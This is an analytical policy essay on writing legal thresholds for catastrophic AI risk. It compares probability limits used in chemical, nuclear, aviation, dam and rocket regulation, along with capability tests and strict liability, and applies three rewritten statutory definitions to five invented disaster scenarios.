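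For the invented model, an agency would probably report all three estimates and base its decision on the mean, if it could defend one. The NRC similarly tells its staff to report expected values with upper and lower bounds where practicable. But if the agency can only present 0.01 percent and 5 percent as separate scenarios, the circular doesn't specify which one it should base its decision on.

The return to the 2003 version also reduces the value of preventing distant disasters. Under that version, agencies normally discount future effects at both 3 and 7 percent a year, while the 2023 version used a default of 2 percent, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A $1 trillion loss in 50 years counts as about $370 billion today at 2 percent, $230 billion at 3 percent and $34 billion at 7 percent. The 2003 version also allows agencies to use an additional, lower rate for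 effects on future generations.

Even the 2023 revision contained little about catastrophes. In comments on the draft, LawAI, a legal research organization, noted that catastrophic risk appeared in a footnote. Under the draft, agencies were to look far enough ahead to include important effects "likely to result from regulation". LawAI asked OMB to make clear that this covered catastrophic threats of very low probability, since an analyst could otherwise take "likely" as a reason to leave them out.

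## Limits that grow stricter as the possible harm grows

A law can set a lower minimum probability for worse disasters. Some safety regulators set probability limits that fall as the number of possible deaths rises, so a very large accident has to be much rarer than a small one. These limits are a working model for a reciprocal test, but regulators wrote them for accidents far smaller than the ones people fear from AI.

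### How an F-N limit works

Engineers draw these limits on a chart called an F-N curve. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The limit usually has the form

F(N) = k / Nᵃ

where k sets how strict the limit is overall and a sets how quickly it falls. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls a limit risk neutral if a = 1 and risk averse if a = 2. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if a = 1, and a hundred times rarer if a = 2.

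| Deaths | a = 1, k = 0.01 | a = 2, k = 0.01 | a = 2, k = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 trillion |

One argument for a = 2 is that the public reacts more strongly to 1,000 deaths in one explosion than to 1,000 deaths in separate car crashes. Dutch flood engineers reached a similar result by limiting expected deaths plus three standard deviations. Compare a 1 percent yearly chance of one death with a one-in-10,000 chance of 100 deaths. Both have 0.01 expected deaths, but the standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1. For a rare accident with probability p, the standard deviation is roughly N√p and far exceeds the expected deaths. Keeping it below a constant c therefore gives

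p ≤ c² / N²

which is a limit with a = 2.

Britain's safety regulator, HSE, moved away from giving large accidents extra weight. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, it told inspectors of chemical sites to rely on expected deaths because researchers had recently questioned the extra weighting.

### Where existing limits come from

The British limit started as a single point, a chance of one in 5,000 a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. HSE based it on the risk from industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which government ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. In its guidance for chemical inspectors, HSE drew a line with a = 1 through that point, which gives k = 0.01. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance, which also told inspectors not to enforce risk reductions for purely societal risks.

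Extending the line to larger disasters changes the result for the two worst invented scenarios. At 10 million deaths, the limit is one in a billion a year, and scenario D exceeds it by a factor of 10,000. For human extinction, the limit is about one in 800 billion a year, and scenario E exceeds it by a factor of 800. But ministers were judging the risk to the people around Canvey Island, not a disaster on this scale.

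The Dutch limit for industrial sites uses a = 2 and k = 0.001. TU Delft explains that authorities can approve a site above the limit if they justify the decision, and that they must also justify accepting a risk below it. Two advisory councils found the limit hard to administer and hard for many people to understand, according to a report for the Ministerie van VROM, the Dutch housing and environment ministry. This was partly because the result is a graph, not a single number or a line on a map.

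Regulators agree much more on the shape of these limits than on the numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries.

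Nuclear regulators set a separate limit for each level of harm instead of using a continuous line. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give the American limits as one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in a million for a large release of radioactivity. Operators estimate these frequencies mainly from the failure rates of individual parts, which can miss events that disable many parts at once, such as the 2011 tsunami that knocked out backup power for several reactors at Fukushima. By then, at least five commercial reactors worldwide had melted down in roughly 14,500 reactor-years, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. That rate is more than three times the American limit for core damage, though it includes Chernobyl, whose design American regulators never licensed.

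American and European aviation rules also use steps. A system failure that would make a crew's work much harder may happen about once in 100,000 flight-hours, a hazardous one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. The last figure came from accident records. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of them were due to aircraft systems. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk among them:

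(1 in a million × 10%) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion

This approach failed with the Boeing 737 MAX because Boeing misjudged severity. The company rated a false activation of MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down, as less than catastrophic, so the software did not have to meet the strictest limit. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. An AI developer that underestimates how many people a failure could kill would likewise apply too lenient a limit.

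Behrens and Özcan trace the first American safety rules for federal dams to a law passed in 1978, two years after the collapse of Teton Dam in Idaho. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of these dams, now uses a guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year for each one. Large dams rarely fail, so engineers have to estimate the risk from a few past failures and their own judgment of each structure. Some dam limits stop falling once the possible death toll reaches a certain size. Australian guidelines from 2003 held the limit for existing dams at one in 100,000 a year for any accident with 100 or more deaths. This is a probability floor, because a dam that could kill 100,000 people has the same limit as one that could kill 100.

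### Capping the harm from a failure

American rocket rules include a limit that doesn't depend on how likely a failure is. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* limits expected public harm to an average of one casualty (a death or serious injury) per 10,000 launches. It also requires protection against what the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls high consequence events, such as accidents with multiple casualties. One way to comply is to show that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause an average of no more than 0.001 casualties if it happened.

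Suppose a rocket has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing over a city, and that failure would cause 0.5 casualties on average. The expected harm is 0.00005 casualties, which is half the ordinary limit, but the average harm if the rocket fails is 500 times the cap on that measure. The operator would then need a reliable way to abort the flight, usually by destroying the rocket, or enough evidence of the rocket's reliability to satisfy the FAA.

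An equivalent AI rule would require a reliable way to shut down any model whose failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure was. A developer that had published a model's weights couldn't comply.

The rocket cap applies to average casualties, so it can miss a small chance of a very large loss. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance of causing 1,000 casualties averages 0.001 casualties, the same as a failure with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one. FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) lists risk profile curves as an alternative, and these can show the larger outcome separately. Both methods rely on simulated failures, and a new rocket has few real flights to check the simulations against.

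The FAA is changing some of these limits. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026) reports that the agency dropped a rolling limit on the risk to aircraft as launches became more frequent. The following month, it proposed changing how operators show that they are protected against multiple-casualty events (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026). Ryan expects a broader overhaul of launch licensing in 2027 (*FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, 2026). An agency can therefore loosen its own limits as an industry grows, unless the legislature fixes them in statute.

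### Choosing a limit for AI

Applying the British line to frontier AI would amount to banning it. For an event that kills 100,000 people, the line allows a probability of one in 10 million a year. Forecasters put the chance of a human-caused epidemic of that size at about 0.2 percent, 20,000 times as high. Most of that risk may have nothing to do with AI, but no developer could prove that its model adds less than one in 10 million. Even the skeptics' forecast for an existential catastrophe is millions of times higher than the line would allow if extended to that many deaths.

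Legislators would therefore have to choose a value of k for AI. Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to choose an acceptable level of risk: look at the risks people already accept, copy the level used in another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Shipping regulators have tried a version of the third, using company revenue to estimate how much benefit justifies the risk of one death. Revenue would be a poor guide for AI because it leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

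A limit on AI misuse also needs a baseline. Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting the increase in risk that a system causes, measured in percentage points. But if the baseline includes competitors' models, every company can argue that its own model adds little risk, and each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use inconsistent baselines.

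*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems into categories such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each with safeguards that the developer has to plan in advance. In an illustrative example, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. But if "serious" were the highest severity category, a 1 percent chance of human extinction would be acceptable too. A table of tiers therefore needs several severity categories above 50 deaths, each with a lower permitted probability than the one below it.

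Caputo and colleagues would define the tiers with numbers where they can. They think cyberattacks are a good place to start, because companies already report incidents and small attacks will probably come before large ones. They consider the severity of a loss of human control too hard to estimate, so for risks like that they would define the tiers by scenarios, or by a model's capabilities if scenarios don't work either.

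Developers have mostly avoided numerical limits. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared the cyberattack thresholds of three leading companies. Google DeepMind's threshold referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without giving a figure. OpenAI's thresholds described what a model can do, and Anthropic's policy no longer had a cyber threshold.

Anterola and colleagues also estimated that, to keep the added harm from a model with strong hacking abilities below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access would allow. The calculation uses an estimate of $500 billion for the damage cybercrime does each year, but the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At $100 billion, the developer could allow about 7.5 percent. The calculation also compares a yearly total with SB 53's limit for a single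 incident, so a regulator couldn't simply adopt the result.

### Testing for a dangerous ability

With capability thresholds, like the tiers in the EU's code of practice, companies don't need to estimate a probability for each decision. To set the thresholds, Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then estimating the capability at which a model would exceed that level. Companies would then rely mostly on capability tests for individual release decisions, because tests are more reliable than estimates of the probability of a disaster.

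Anterola and colleagues propose such a threshold based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average. No model completed the whole attack before April 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10. Under the proposal, a model would need stronger safeguards once its success rate was distinguishable from zero, regardless of how much damage was estimated.

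Under the proposal's statistical rule, one lucky attempt can trigger the threshold, even though the proposal is meant to prevent this. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the interval it specifies, one success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25 percent. A regulator who wanted more protection against luck could require a lower end of at least 5 percent, which would take three successes in ten. The result also depends on computing power, because a model that fails every attempt may succeed when given more.

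Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often leave out who might cause the harm and what defenses exist, so these thresholds may also restrict models that pose little danger. A model that could help make a pathogen might add almost no risk if nobody dangerous had access to it.

A capability threshold covers only the abilities that someone has thought to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's policy, under which a catastrophic outcome counts only if the company can identify how it would happen and simulate a threat scenario. This requirement excludes vague fears, but it would also exclude a real danger that nobody yet knew how to simulate.

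### Strict liability after a disaster

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if the company was not careless, so nobody has to agree on a probability beforehand. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states published in July 2026, would apply strict liability to frontier AI. Developers would be liable for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, and they couldn't argue in defense that a model had acted unexpectedly.

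The bill adds up deaths over twelve months, so it covers many small attacks that together kill 100 people, whereas SB 53 counts only deaths from a single incident. The bill also mostly avoids words about likelihood, except for models with published weights, whose developers would be liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes within five years of release.

Strict liability would give companies a reason to prevent disasters that a regulator had dismissed as too unlikely. But as with negligence, the incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. If damages are $10 million per death, a company worth $50 billion can pay for at most 5,000 deaths.

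The bill would let victims sue any frontier developer that contributed to the model, so more than one company might have to pay. But it doesn't require developers to carry insurance or set money aside. An insurance requirement could increase the money available to victims and give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards, but it couldn't cover a disaster as large as scenario D.

### Three ways to rewrite a conjunctive definition

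A simple conjunctive law might define a covered risk as "a scenario with a yearly probability of at least 1 percent that would kill at least 50 people". A legislature could rewrite it in these ways:

- **Reciprocal:** "a scenario that would kill at least 50 people and whose yearly probability is at least one divided by the number of people it would kill"
- **Severity-first:** "a scenario that would kill at least 50 people, unless its yearly probability is below one in a million"
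- **Capability-based:** "any risk from a model that substantially improves novices' success, in a controlled trial, at the main steps of making a dangerous pathogen"

The five invented scenarios don't specify a technology, so to apply the capability test we assume that A and B are industrial accidents caused by faulty AI control software, C and D are biological attacks planned with an AI model, and E is a model escaping human control.

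| Definition | A: 10%, 5 deaths | B: 2%, 100 deaths | C: 0.1%, 100,000 deaths | D: 0.001%, 10 million deaths | E: one in a billion, 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Reciprocal | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Severity-first | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Capability-based | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The reciprocal definition covers the most scenarios, but it could also produce the most false alarms. For human extinction, its minimum probability is one in 8 billion a year, and nobody could show that the risk from a new technology was below that. Almost any story about a technology causing extinction would then bring that technology under the law. Requiring credible scientific evidence for each scenario would exclude most of these stories, but people would still argue about what counts as credible.

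A developer could challenge both the estimated probability and the estimated death toll in court. A legislature could avoid the formula by writing, as the judges did in *Ethyl*, that a more serious harm can meet the threshold at a lower probability, but the law would then be as vague as that decision.

How much the severity-first definition covers depends heavily on who has to prove whether the exemption applies. If the developer had to prove that the probability was below one in a million, it would need around 3 million independent tests without a disaster to show this statistically, so it could almost never use the exemption. If the regulator had to prove that the probability was higher, the definition might cover very little. To cover E as well, a legislature could remove the exemption for any scenario that would kill more than a billion people.

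The capability-based definition is the easiest to apply, because a judge can check whether a trial took place and what the results were. But it misses B, the one scenario the original definition covers. It would need separate tests for industrial control and loss of control, and may still miss dangers nobody has anticipated. It also produces a false alarm whenever a model passes the test but other obstacles would stop an attack.

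A test written into the statute would soon be out of date. Anterola and colleagues rejected one well-known hacking benchmark because models already scored about 93 percent on it, which left little room to tell them apart. The statute could let an agency choose and update the tests. Developers could then challenge each choice in court, including the number of attempts and the computing budget, so the statute would need to give the agency clear authority to make these choices.
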